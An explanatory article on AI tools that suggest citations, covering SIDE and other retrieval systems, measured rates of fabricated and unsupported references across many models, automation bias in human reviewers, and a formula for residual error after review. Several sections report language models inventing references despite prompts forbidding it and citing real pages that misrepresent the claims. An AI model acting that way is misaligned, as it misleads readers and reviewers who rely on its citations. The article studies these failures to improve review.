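# AI-suggested citations and human approval: over-reliance and when review catches errors

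## How AI proposes sources and what the reviewer must decide

An AI-suggested citation is a source that a computer system finds for a stated claim and offers to a person, the *reviewer*, who accepts or rejects it. The source or passage offered is the *suggestion*. Scholars use such systems to compile reference lists, and engineers have built them for Wikipedia's volunteer editors, whose rules require a source for any claim that readers are likely to challenge. A source *supports* a claim when a careful reader can confirm the claim from it. Many citations failed this test before AI was involved. Bornmann and Leibel (2025) report in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* that most studies of published papers find errors in 10% to 20% of citations, and one explanation they give is that authors cite work they have not properly read.

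### From a claim to a suggestion

Suppose a writer wants a source for the sentence "Patients who take opioids for chronic pain rarely become addicted." The system must first turn the sentence into a search query. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes SIDE, a tool built for Wikipedia that does this in two ways. One neural network writes search words from the claim and its surroundings, including the section and article titles. Another converts the same text into a list of numbers and looks for passages with similar numbers, which helps it find sources that make the point in different words.

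Newer systems search repeatedly. *CiteGuard* (2025) gives a language model search tools and instructions for when a search finds nothing useful. The model should then search for parts of the claim separately, in queries of about three words, because a citation probably supports only the idea just before it and not the full sentence. This makes sources easier to find, but a reviewer may receive a source for one part of a sentence and take it as support for all of it.

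The search returns candidates, and another model ranks them by how likely they are to support the claim. In SIDE, this model scores every passage against the claim and gives each document the score of its best passage. Petroni and colleagues trained it to rank candidates, not to decide whether any of them is good enough. The top suggestion is therefore the best of what the search found, but it may still be a bad source.

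For the opioid sentence, the AI's top suggestion would likely be "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", a letter published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. The title matches the claim almost word for word, the journal is a leading one, and the letter had been cited 608 times by 2017, according to *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis* (Becker and Fiellin, 2017). A reviewer in a hurry would accept the letter, even though it does not support the sentence.

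A language model that writes references from memory does not search for them. It generates a reference as it generates any other text, so nothing guarantees that the work exists. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The test was hard because 50 of the 69 passages had been published with an invented reference, and some of those may have had no obvious correct one.

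### Four questions behind one click

A reviewer who clicks "accept" answers several questions at once:

1. Does the work exist, and does the reference describe it correctly?
2. Does it support the whole claim?
3. Is it reliable?
4. Is there a better source, or one that contradicts it?

A *fabricated reference* cites a work that does not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of conference papers on language technology, lists one for a system that supposedly "beats vanilla llms by 94", with a preprint number ending in 12345. Most are harder to spot because they have the right format and suit the context. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) calls them nearly indistinguishable from real ones until somebody checks. The reviewer has to search for the title, follow the identifier, and confirm that both lead to the same work, because a working link can lead to a different paper. One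 model that Topaz and colleagues tested gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics. When the title and identifier did match, the author list was correct only about half the time; models usually kept the real first author and invented the others. A system that retrieves documents from an index should rarely invent a work, but it can still get the authors wrong if a language model fills in the details.

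The 1980 letter passes this check but fails on the second question, which makes it an *unsupported citation*, meaning a citation to a real work that does not support the claim. Wikipedia editors call this "failed verification". The letter concerned hospital inpatients, about a third of whom received narcotics, and its conclusion covered only patients with no history of addiction. The drafted sentence is about people who take opioids for chronic pain, mostly at home and for a long time. A reviewer could not learn this from the title, but the letter is five sentences long and takes under a minute to read. CBS News reported that most of the authors who cited it left out that the patients were in hospital.

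Support also comes in degrees, because a single sentence can contain several claims. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), from an annual evaluation of search systems, describes trained assessors who grade each cited passage as full, partial or no support, with partial support counting half. *InsightRAG* (2026) uses a similar scale but combines full and partial support into one "supported" rate. The letter could reasonably earn "partial" for the opioid sentence because it is about narcotics and addiction and says that addiction was rare. An accept button has no partial option, so each reviewer must decide alone whether to accept a partly supported claim, and two careful reviewers may decide differently even if neither has missed anything.

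Judging whether a source is reliable takes different knowledge from checking whether it supports a claim. If the writer had claimed only that addiction was rare among hospital inpatients, the letter would have matched the claim but still been weak evidence. CBS News reported that David Juurlink, who led a 2017 analysis of the letter's citations, considered hospital databases in 1980 too limited to rule out further cases, including those doctors discovered after patients went home. A reviewer can see this weakness only by asking how the data were collected, which a matching passage rarely explains. *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases* (2018), a doctoral thesis on news citations in Wikipedia, includes reliability in its definition of a good citation: the source should entail the statement, the statement should be central to the source, and the source should be authoritative.

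To answer the last question, the reviewer has to search beyond the AI's suggestion. Here, the contrary evidence includes an editor's note that the journal attached to the letter in 2017. The note warned, as Becker and Fiellin recount, that others had cited the letter "heavily and uncritically". A reviewer who opened the letter on the journal's website would have a good chance of seeing the note, but one who read a passage from a stored copy would not. A system that searches for supporting sources would not necessarily look for it either.

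### Design choices

How much of this work the reviewer does depends partly on the tool. Some tools find a source for a finished claim, as SIDE does, and others cite while they write. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared both approaches on four datasets. They found a trade-off between coverage and correctness, and retrieval was the main influence on quality in both. A reviewer who drafted the opioid sentence knows roughly what a source would have to show, but also has a stake in finding one. A reviewer who gets the sentence and the source together from a chatbot may know nothing about the subject, but can fix a mismatch by changing the sentence.

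A tool may suggest one source or several. Several sources let the reviewer compare, but choosing the best of five is a different task from deciding whether any of them is adequate. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes showing two small sets of passages for each claim, one supporting it and one refuting it, and letting the system abstain when it cannot decide. This gives the reviewer evidence on the fourth question, but only from contrary passages that the search has already retrieved.

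The reviewer may see a title, an *evidence passage* (text quoted from the source, without a conclusion), the full text, or an *AI verdict* (the system's statement that the source does or does not support the claim). An evidence passage saves time, but only if it is a real quotation. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a citation checker in which a language model picks out up to ten sentences from the source. The model sometimes paraphrases or shortens them, so the designers added a step that matches each one to an actual sentence in the paper. The instructions in *InsightRAG* require an AI judge to read the complete paper and forbid it to infer support from the title. A human reviewer who sees only a title and two buttons must either open the paper or infer support from the title, which the AI judge may not do.

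Smaller design decisions change how much effort it takes to accept or reject a source. An inattentive reviewer will accept every suggestion if sources enter the text by default, but will only leave gaps if each source needs approval. If the tool requires a reason for rejecting a source but not for accepting one, accepting is easier. A designer could reverse this by asking the reviewer to mark the supporting sentence before accepting. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue for obstacles of this general kind, which they call "epistemic friction".

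It matters who reviews, because the writer of the claim, a Wikipedia volunteer, a paid crowd worker and a specialist have different knowledge. Anyone can confirm that a link opens the right paper, but it is harder to judge whether a hospital letter says anything about chronic pain. Topaz and colleagues think that judging whether a source supports a claim requires experts, though they did not test this themselves.

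### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In a 1992 simulation described by Jovchevski and colleagues, Kathleen Mosier and co-workers gave pilots an engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the healthy engine. Three quarters shut it down, compared with one quarter of pilots who had a traditional checklist.

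Mosier and others distinguished two errors. A person makes an *error of commission* by following a wrong instruction although other information contradicts it, and an *error of omission* by missing a problem because the system gave no alert. Accepting the 1980 letter as a source for the opioid sentence would be an error of commission. If a tool that flags doubtful citations doesn't flag the letter, and an editor therefore never looks at it, that is an error of omission.

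Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared the mistakes of two groups in a flight simulation, one with a computer that watched the instruments and recommended actions and one without. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives full results for an experiment of this design with 80 students. The students with the computer knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always right. Of six events that the computer failed to announce, they missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the computer's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Overall, though, students with the computer responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

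Another experiment in the same report tested ways to reduce these errors. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify did not reliably help either. Students who were taught about the two errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions out of six on average, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but the teaching had no effect on omissions.

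In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this literature and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, they also concluded that bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting analysis. That would be a reason to worry more about an AI verdict than about an evidence passage. However, findings from the cockpit may not apply to citation review. The students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge that was always right, but they had to steer at the same time. A reviewer usually has more time, but must open and read a document that may be ambiguous.

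Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people never consult the evidence against the system's output. In the strong form, they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. A reviewer who accepts the letter after reading only its title shows the weak form, while one who reads that the patients were in hospital but accepts it because the screen shows "supported" shows the strong form. Making the passage easier to reach might help only the first reviewer.

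*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring one that is right. Parasuraman and Riley drew much the same distinction for automation in general, using the words "misuse" and "disuse". Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results, whereas automation bias describes how a person reached them. A reviewer who reads a source carefully, misunderstands it and approves a wrong citation has over-relied without any automation bias.

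Trust questionnaires do not capture over-reliance, because someone with a moderate score may still rely on the system far too much. In the experiment that Skitka reports, students thought the computer's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Trust was still relevant, because students who believed more strongly that the computer improved their accuracy also made more errors.

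An acceptance rate doesn't show whether a reviewer can tell good suggestions from wrong ones. If 80 of 100 suggestions are good and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who accepts only the good ones has an acceptance rate of 80%. So does a reviewer who ignores quality and accepts 64 good ones and 16 wrong ones. To distinguish the two reviewers, someone has to know which suggestions were wrong, either from an independent check or from having planted the errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) applied this standard in a review of experiments on AI advice, excluding studies that measured only agreement with the AI, accuracy or changes of mind. The review kept 22 studies from 729 search results, and in 20 of them the participants were novices.

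## How often suggestions are wrong and how much error review can remove

Models that write references from memory still invent many of them. Models that search the web now invent few, but they often cite real pages that don't support the claim. The two error rates are worth keeping separate because software can find most invented references, but someone has to read a source to check whether it supports the claim.

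### Fabricated references

How often a model fabricates references when it answers without search depends heavily on the model and the request. In tests by Topaz and colleagues in April and July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a fabricated reference in 10.2% of its responses, and Ministral 3B, a very small model, did so in 98.4%. Claude's figure is low partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated.

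Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, set an easier task. They asked for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, so a model could name the papers it could cite most reliably. On March 10, 2026, with search turned off, DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 invented 27% and Grok-4 invented 50%, although the prompt prohibited invented references.

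News reports sometimes count smaller mistakes as fabrication. Gus Mallett's article for Tech.co (2025) has the headline "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time". The study behind it, by Jake Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University, found that GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 references, or 19.9%. Another 64 named real papers but had errors such as a wrong date or page number. The total is more than half only if both groups are counted.

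Search removes most fabrication. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five AI tools could find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July and August 2026, and every article they named existed, though a few had the wrong title. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) tested tools on heart disease and found no fabricated references when the researchers asked for up to ten. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh on a list. The model may have run out of real papers that fitted, so the last sources in a list of twenty are probably the ones to check first.

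Users don't always know whether a model has searched. Another 2026 study, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, tested the model's default version with questions based on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons. The model fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%), a rate between those typical with and without search.

A reference can name a real paper but give the wrong identifier for it. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports on a preprint by Shin and colleagues, who had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with search turned on. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, an index of medical papers, and found faults in 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the faulty references, 77% gave a PubMed number that belonged to a different article, and only 0.6%, fewer than 15 in total, were fabricated.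 When the number is wrong, the paper named in the reference may still support the claim. The wrong numbers therefore do not justify Yesil Science's description of these errors as citing real papers for claims they never made.

Models can also invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, studied ten older systems, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses these systems cited were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. The researchers then let three models correct their own answers with a short program that tests links. This cut the share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reviewer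 whose tool runs such a check should seldom see a dead link.

### Unsupported citations

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. An AI judge then checked whether the cited pages contained the stated facts. It found support for 77% of claims by Claude Opus 4.5, 48% by GPT-5.4 and 39% by GPT-5 Mini, which leaves 23% to 61% unsupported. These estimates of unsupported claims may be too high because the researchers applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some the model may not have meant it to cover, and counted uncertain cases as failures.

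More searching made the results worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 90% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. An answer that draws on many sources can therefore look better researched yet need more checking.

The largest measurement is from *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which put 11,200 questions from online forums to ten models with search and collected 761,495 citations whose pages could be retrieved. An AI judge, which mostly agreed with human raters on a sample, found that 30.6% of the citing sentences misrepresented their source. The rate was 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model and 42.3% for GPT-5. Even a low rate adds up when an answer has many citations. A Claude Sonnet model misrepresented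 13.1% of its sources, but because it gave nearly 13 citations per answer, 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such error.

The measured error rate depends heavily on how strictly the judge defines support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave models sections of medical guidelines and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%, or 97.7% if partial support counts. For GPT-5.4, full support was 75.6%. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, full support for Claude Opus 5's claims rose to 85.1%. In many cases, then, the guideline supported the claim but the model had quoted too little of it, so a strict reviewer who saw only the quotation would reject a good source.

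The measured error rate also depends on which checker is used. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that summarises forum posts. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were found unsupported by both. A gap of ten or fifteen percentage points between two search tools may therefore mean little if different checkers graded them.

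In all these tests, the system wrote the claim and cited a source for it in the same answer. A tool like SIDE starts from a sentence somebody else has written, so it could do better or worse. For such a tool, 10% and 30% are reasonable starting guesses for the share of suggested sources that don't support the sentence, but they are only guesses.

### What review leaves behind

The *residual error*, *r*, is the share of accepted suggestions that are wrong. Three numbers determine it: the share of all suggestions that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer rejects (the *catch rate*, *d*), and the share of good suggestions that the reviewer rejects (the *false rejection rate*, *f*).

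Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 10 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the good ones. The reviewer accepts 3 of the 10 wrong suggestions and 81 of the 90 good ones. Of the 84 accepted sources, 3 are wrong, or about 3.6%. In general:

r = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The top line is the share of suggestions that are wrong and accepted, and the bottom line is the share that the reviewer accepts in total. The rates of 70% and 10% are only for illustration. With those rates, the results for other cases are as follows:

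| Wrong suggestions per 100 | Suggestions checked | Wrong ones accepted | Good ones accepted | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | all | 9 | 63 | 12.5% |
| 10 | all | 3 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 10 | one in ten | 9.3 | 89.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | all | 0.3 | 89.1 | 0.3% |

Review at these rates cuts the odds that a source is wrong to a third of their starting value, whatever that value is. If 10 of 100 suggestions are wrong, the odds fall from 1 to 9 (10 wrong to 90 good) to 1 to 27 (3 to 81). The same review leaves far more errors when the tool is worse. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, a reviewer has to catch about 98% of the wrong ones to bring the remaining error rate below 1%.

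For a reviewer who ignores quality, *d* and *f* are equal, so *r* equals *e* and the review achieves nothing.

A reviewer who spot-checks one suggestion in ten and accepts the rest catches only 7% of the errors (third row of the table), and users of AI search rarely open the cited pages at all. A spot check is more useful as a test of the whole batch. If 3 of 10 sources chosen at random from a batch of 100 fail, the reviewer has good reason to read the other 90.

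Choosing which references to check also helps. In the experiment by Seifi and Seyfi, 54.1% of the fabricated references had no identifier such as a DOI, compared with 26.0% of the others. Someone who looked up only the references without identifiers would have checked about a third of the list and covered just over half of the fabrications. This would not have worked for DeepSeek-V3, which supplied an identifier for every reference it invented.

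Software can also review citations. According to Yesil Science, Shin and colleagues had a language model check 270 references in several steps. It flagged 60 of the 62 that experts had judged faulty and passed 98.6% of the sound ones. By the formula, a check this accurate would reduce an error rate of 23% to about 1%. However, most of the faults were probably wrong identifiers, which a program can look up. The errors that remain after such a check are mainly errors of meaning, so a reviewer who catches 70% of all errors may catch a smaller share of these.

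### When a check is worth the effort

A check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by what the error would cost, exceeds the cost of checking. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators verified claims from AI answers from scratch at about $7.50 per claim. At that price, checking a suggestion with a 30% chance of being wrong is worthwhile if the mistake would cost more than $25. The threshold rises to $75 for a 10% chance and $750 for a 1% chance. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the $75 threshold becomes about $107. Most citation checks should cost less than $7.50, because the annotators had to find evidence as well as read it, and three people labelled each claim.

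Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) recount in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly argue that people over-rely on AI when they judge that the risk of accepting a wrong answer doesn't justify the time and thought needed to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand, and people used them more often when good performance earned a larger reward.

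If this is right, a reviewer who accepts a source unread may have decided that the check was not worth the effort. The reviewer does the work, while much of the harm from a bad citation falls on readers. A volunteer who spends ten minutes on a source gets little in return, even if thousands of people will later rely on the sentence that cites it. Telling that volunteer to be careful changes neither the effort nor the reward, but opening the source at the right page makes the check less work.

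The effort of checking explains only part of why people accept wrong suggestions. Students in Skitka's flight simulation could check the computer's instructions by glancing at a gauge, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues found that explanations containing examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand but were associated with more reliance on its wrong advice. Explanations that are easy to read may persuade people instead of helping them check.

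### When errors are rare

As tools improve, a reviewer gets less from each check. If 1 suggestion in 100 is wrong and the reviewer checks all 100 at the rates used above, they reject an average of 9.9 good sources and 0.7 bad ones, so more than nine in ten rejections are mistakes. The reviewer could reasonably respond by rejecting fewer suggestions, but they would probably also catch fewer real errors.

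People also tend to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 20%.

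Neither experiment involved citations. The email task is closer to citation review because people had to read, but checking a citation takes longer and may require interpreting a difficult paper. The effect could be stronger in citation review, because someone who has read fifty sound sources has good reason to stop reading. It could also be weaker, because each source gets separate attention.

A more accurate tool would still leave fewer errors overall, even if reviewers caught far fewer of its mistakes. If 1% of suggestions were wrong and the catch rate fell from 70% to 40%, the residual error would roughly double, from about 0.3% to 0.7%. That is still far below the 3.6% that remains when 10% are wrong and the reviewer catches 70%. The danger is greater if people stop reviewing and then use the tool on a harder subject, where its error rate is higher.

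### What the formula leaves out

The residual error covers only the sources that a tool proposes. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested whether five tools could find 102 known articles. The best tool found 42, the worst found 7, and all five together found 57. A reviewer could have correctly approved all 57, for a residual error of zero, without learning that the other 45 existed.

The tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, partly because of paywalls and because one journal's older issues exist online only as scanned images. When the researchers logged in through a university library, one tool found 82 articles instead of 42, and another found 79 instead of 15. A reviewer without library access may therefore get sources that are newer and more freely available but not necessarily better.

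A source can also support a claim and still be a poor choice. Seo and colleagues judged that 27.1% of citations came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Unsuitable sources made up 30.1% of the Claude Haiku model's citations but only 8.0% of GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 often misrepresented its sources and did so more than the Claude Haiku model. A reviewer who checks only whether sources support the claims would therefore prefer the Claude Haiku model and approve many unsuitable sources.

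Sometimes a reputable source is wrong. One of the AI-written summaries in the Spanish plume study described the plume as a warm, moist layer of air, but the original 1968 definition has warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several published articles contain the same error, so a reviewer who opened one of them would confirm the claim, and the formula would count the citation as good.

It also assumes a single reviewer. How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. In the example with 10 wrong suggestions, the first reviewer lets 3 through. If the second has an independent 70% chance of catching each of them, 0.9 remain and the residual error falls to 1.2%. If the same 3 suggestions mislead both reviewers, the second review removes no errors. If it also removes a tenth of the good sources, the residual error rises slightly, to 4.0%.

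Two reviewers who see the same thing are likely to make the same mistakes. Two people who read only the title of the 1980 opioid letter would probably both accept it, and in Skitka's flight simulation a second crew member made no significant difference. A second reviewer is more likely to notice what the first one missed if they are given only the claim and have to look for a source without seeing the tool's suggestion.

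## Preference studies: Wikipedia users judging sources found by AI

The formula for residual error uses the number of wrong suggestions and the number of good ones that reviewers reject. The tests of SIDE, the Wikipedia tool described earlier, measured neither. Petroni and colleagues mostly asked people which of two sources they preferred. Preferences are easier to collect than error rates because nobody has to establish the right answer first.

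### How SIDE chose a replacement

SIDE searched a copy of 134 million web pages from August 2019, split into about 906 million passages. For each claim, its keyword and neural searches each collected 100 passages. The scoring model, a version of the language model BERT, then rated these passages and the page Wikipedia already cited. If a new page scored higher, SIDE proposed it as a replacement.

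The models learned from about 3.8 million citations in English Wikipedia. The keyword model learned to turn a claim into the title of the page that Wikipedia cited for it, and the scoring model learned to rank that page above other search results. Nobody labelled the citations as good or bad, so the models learned from poor ones too. Petroni and colleagues knew this, but found that existing citations were good enough on average to be useful. SIDE therefore learned to pick the sources editors would cite, which usually, but not always, support the claim.

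Scientific American's 2023 news report *A More Reliable Wikipedia Could Come from AI Research Assistants* describes SIDE as trained on "featured" articles, the 0.09% that Wikipedia's editors single out for quality. But according to the 2022 preprint, the researchers left featured articles out of the training data to keep them for testing.

### Finding the existing source again

Petroni and colleagues first tested SIDE without human judges, by checking how often its top choice for 4,568 citations was the page Wikipedia already cited. The two matched in 48.3% of cases overall and 47.3% in featured articles. Keyword search alone ranked the existing page first in 24.5% of cases, and neural search alone in 17.1%. The two searches together found the existing page in 85% of cases, so most of the misses happened when SIDE ranked the candidates.

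The 48.3% is not an accuracy rate, because a different top choice may be just as good. For example, dozens of pages could support a sentence about an election result. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers included only citations whose pages were in SIDE's copy of the web. Wikipedia also cites books and other documents that SIDE could not search.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether low scores identify bad citations. They mixed 738 citations from featured articles with 730 that editors had tagged as failed verification. At a strict threshold, SIDE flagged only 15% of the failed citations, but about 90% of its flags were correct. However, half of the citations in this mixture were bad. If SIDE flagged good and bad citations at the same rates in articles where one citation in ten fails, only about half of its flags would be correct. A much simpler method,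 based only on how specific the web address was, also did fairly well, because many failed citations link to a home page instead of an article.

### Crowd workers compare two passages

For the main human test, Petroni and colleagues selected 2,016 claims for which SIDE had scored its own suggestion above the existing citation. Five crowd workers per claim compared a passage from each source, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better supported the claim. The majority preferred SIDE's source more than 60% of the time overall, and 70% of the time for the 10% of citations that SIDE ranked as most likely to fail.

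The researchers selected only claims for which SIDE had ranked its own source above the existing one, and the workers agreed with that ranking more often than not. When SIDE ranked the existing source first, the workers had no pair to compare. The result therefore doesn't show that SIDE finds better sources than Wikipedia's editors do in general.

The workers often disagreed with each other. Their preferences had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two answers were equally common, two workers would have agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The workers agreed even less about whether each passage contained full, partial or no evidence for the claim, with a kappa of 0.11 for the existing sources and 0.09 for SIDE's.

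Random disagreement pulls a result towards 50%, so it cannot explain SIDE's lead, but a habit the workers shared could. For example, if they tended to choose the passage that repeated more words from the claim, they would have favoured a system trained to find close matches. The format may also have helped SIDE. SIDE suggested a page because one passage scored highly, whereas an editor might have cited an article whose evidence was spread over several paragraphs. A worker who saw one passage from each would have underrated the editor's choice.

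### Good sources that looked bad

Petroni and colleagues then rechecked 136 of the existing citations for which the workers had found no evidence. They found the following:

| Result of the recheck | Share |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the claim | 41.3% |
| Evidence for part of the claim | 18.2% |
| Full evidence in one passage | 16.7% |
| Full evidence spread over several passages | 13.5% |
| Evidence outside the stored text, for example in a video | 7.1% |
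| Source behind a paywall | 3.2% |

(The percentages fit a total of 126 citations, not 136, so the researchers may have left ten out.)

In about 30% of cases the source fully supported the claim, and an editor who acted on the workers' verdict would have removed a good citation. Nearly half of these sources had their evidence spread over several passages, so no single passage could have been enough. For the rest, one passage was enough, but either SIDE showed the workers a different one or they misread the right one. In a separate check on more than 500 sources, workers preferred SIDE's passage to a random one from the same source over 80% of the time. Doing better than a random passage is only weak evidence that SIDE's choice can represent a whole article.

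The 30% is a share of the rejected sources, so it does not give the false rejection rate, which is the share of good sources that the workers rejected. If 30 of 100 rejected sources were good, the workers might have seen 60 good sources and rejected half of them, or seen 600 and rejected 5%. The catch rate is also unknown, because the researchers did not report a similar recheck of the accepted sources.

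### Wikipedia users and the answer "neither"

The test closest to real citation approval was an online demo for Wikipedia users. Petroni and colleagues chose claims whose existing citations had very low scores, and asked users whether they would verify each claim with the existing source, SIDE's top suggestion, or neither. Users didn't know which source was which, but they could read the full text of both.

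By the time of the preprint, 43 users had given 106 answers on about 60 claims. They chose SIDE's source 26% of the time and the existing one 16% of the time, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). The preprint reports a combined 65% for SIDE's source or neither, which leaves 39% for "neither".

The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2023. Scientific American reported its results as 21% for SIDE's source, 10% for the existing one and 39% with no preference. The 39% almost certainly means that users rejected both sources, not that they found them equally good. The demo offered "neither" as an answer, the preprint's figures imply the same percentage for it, and Aleksandra Urman, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told the magazine that users were twice as likely to prefer neither source as to prefer SIDE's. The three figures add up to 70%,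 and the article does not explain the other 30%.

*Can machines assist humans in verifying world knowledge?*, a post by Petroni and Bevilacqua on the website of the company where both then worked, correctly reports that users preferred SIDE's suggestions to the original citations more often than the reverse. However, users chose "neither" more often than either source. Urman pointed out that an editor who rejects both sources still has to search for another.

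The crowd workers and the Wikipedia users may have agreed more than the headline figures suggest. Among the users, 21% chose SIDE's source and 10% chose the other, so SIDE won 68% of the cases where users picked a source, close to the workers' 70%. Unlike the workers, the users could also reject both sources, and 39% did (the figures don't account for the other 30%). A comparison without this option would have counted many of these rejections as wins for SIDE.

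The demo suggests that users would have rejected at least 39% of SIDE's suggestions if the tool had an accept button. The figure could be higher, because some users who chose the existing source may also have found SIDE's inadequate. Nobody established which rejections were correct. SIDE had also picked these claims because it rated their existing citations as likely to fail, so the claims may have been unusually hard to source.

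### A better source can still fail

Much of the work on SIDE took place at Meta, and the examples Meta used to promote it illustrate the problem. One was a Wikipedia claim that Joe Hipp, a member of the Blackfeet Tribe, was the first Native American to compete for the World Boxing Association's heavyweight title. According to Meta's *How AI could help make Wikipedia entries more accurate* (2022), the existing citation led to a page that mentioned neither Hipp nor boxing. SIDE found a newspaper passage describing him as the first Native American to challenge for the world heavyweight championship. Anyone would prefer that passage to an irrelevant page, but it doesn't name the World Boxing Association, one of several bodies that award a world title.

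In the other example, Wikipedia stated that the Los Angeles Philharmonic had appointed Simon Woods its "president and chief executive officer". The existing citation was a press release about a different orchestra. SIDE suggested a post on Violinist.com, which gave the right person, orchestra and starting date but called the job "Chief Executive Director". A strict reviewer would call both of SIDE's suggestions partial support, but a reviewer asked only to pick the better source would not need to notice that the support was incomplete.

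SIDE could also suggest a worse source. In one example from the preprint, a Wikipedia passage describes the leader of Britain First, a far-right British party, handing over to his deputy in November 2016. The existing source, which reported that he had stood down in her favour, scored 2.6. A *Guardian* article about the deputy's conviction for harassment, published while she was still deputy leader, scored 9.97. The *Guardian* passage printed in the preprint does not mention the handover. Petroni and colleagues present the case as one in which both scores were fairly low, which might mean that the claim is hard to verify. But a tool that proposes the higher-scoring page would offer the *Guardian* article, and an editor who trusted the scores would replace a partly supporting source with one that seems to support the claim less.

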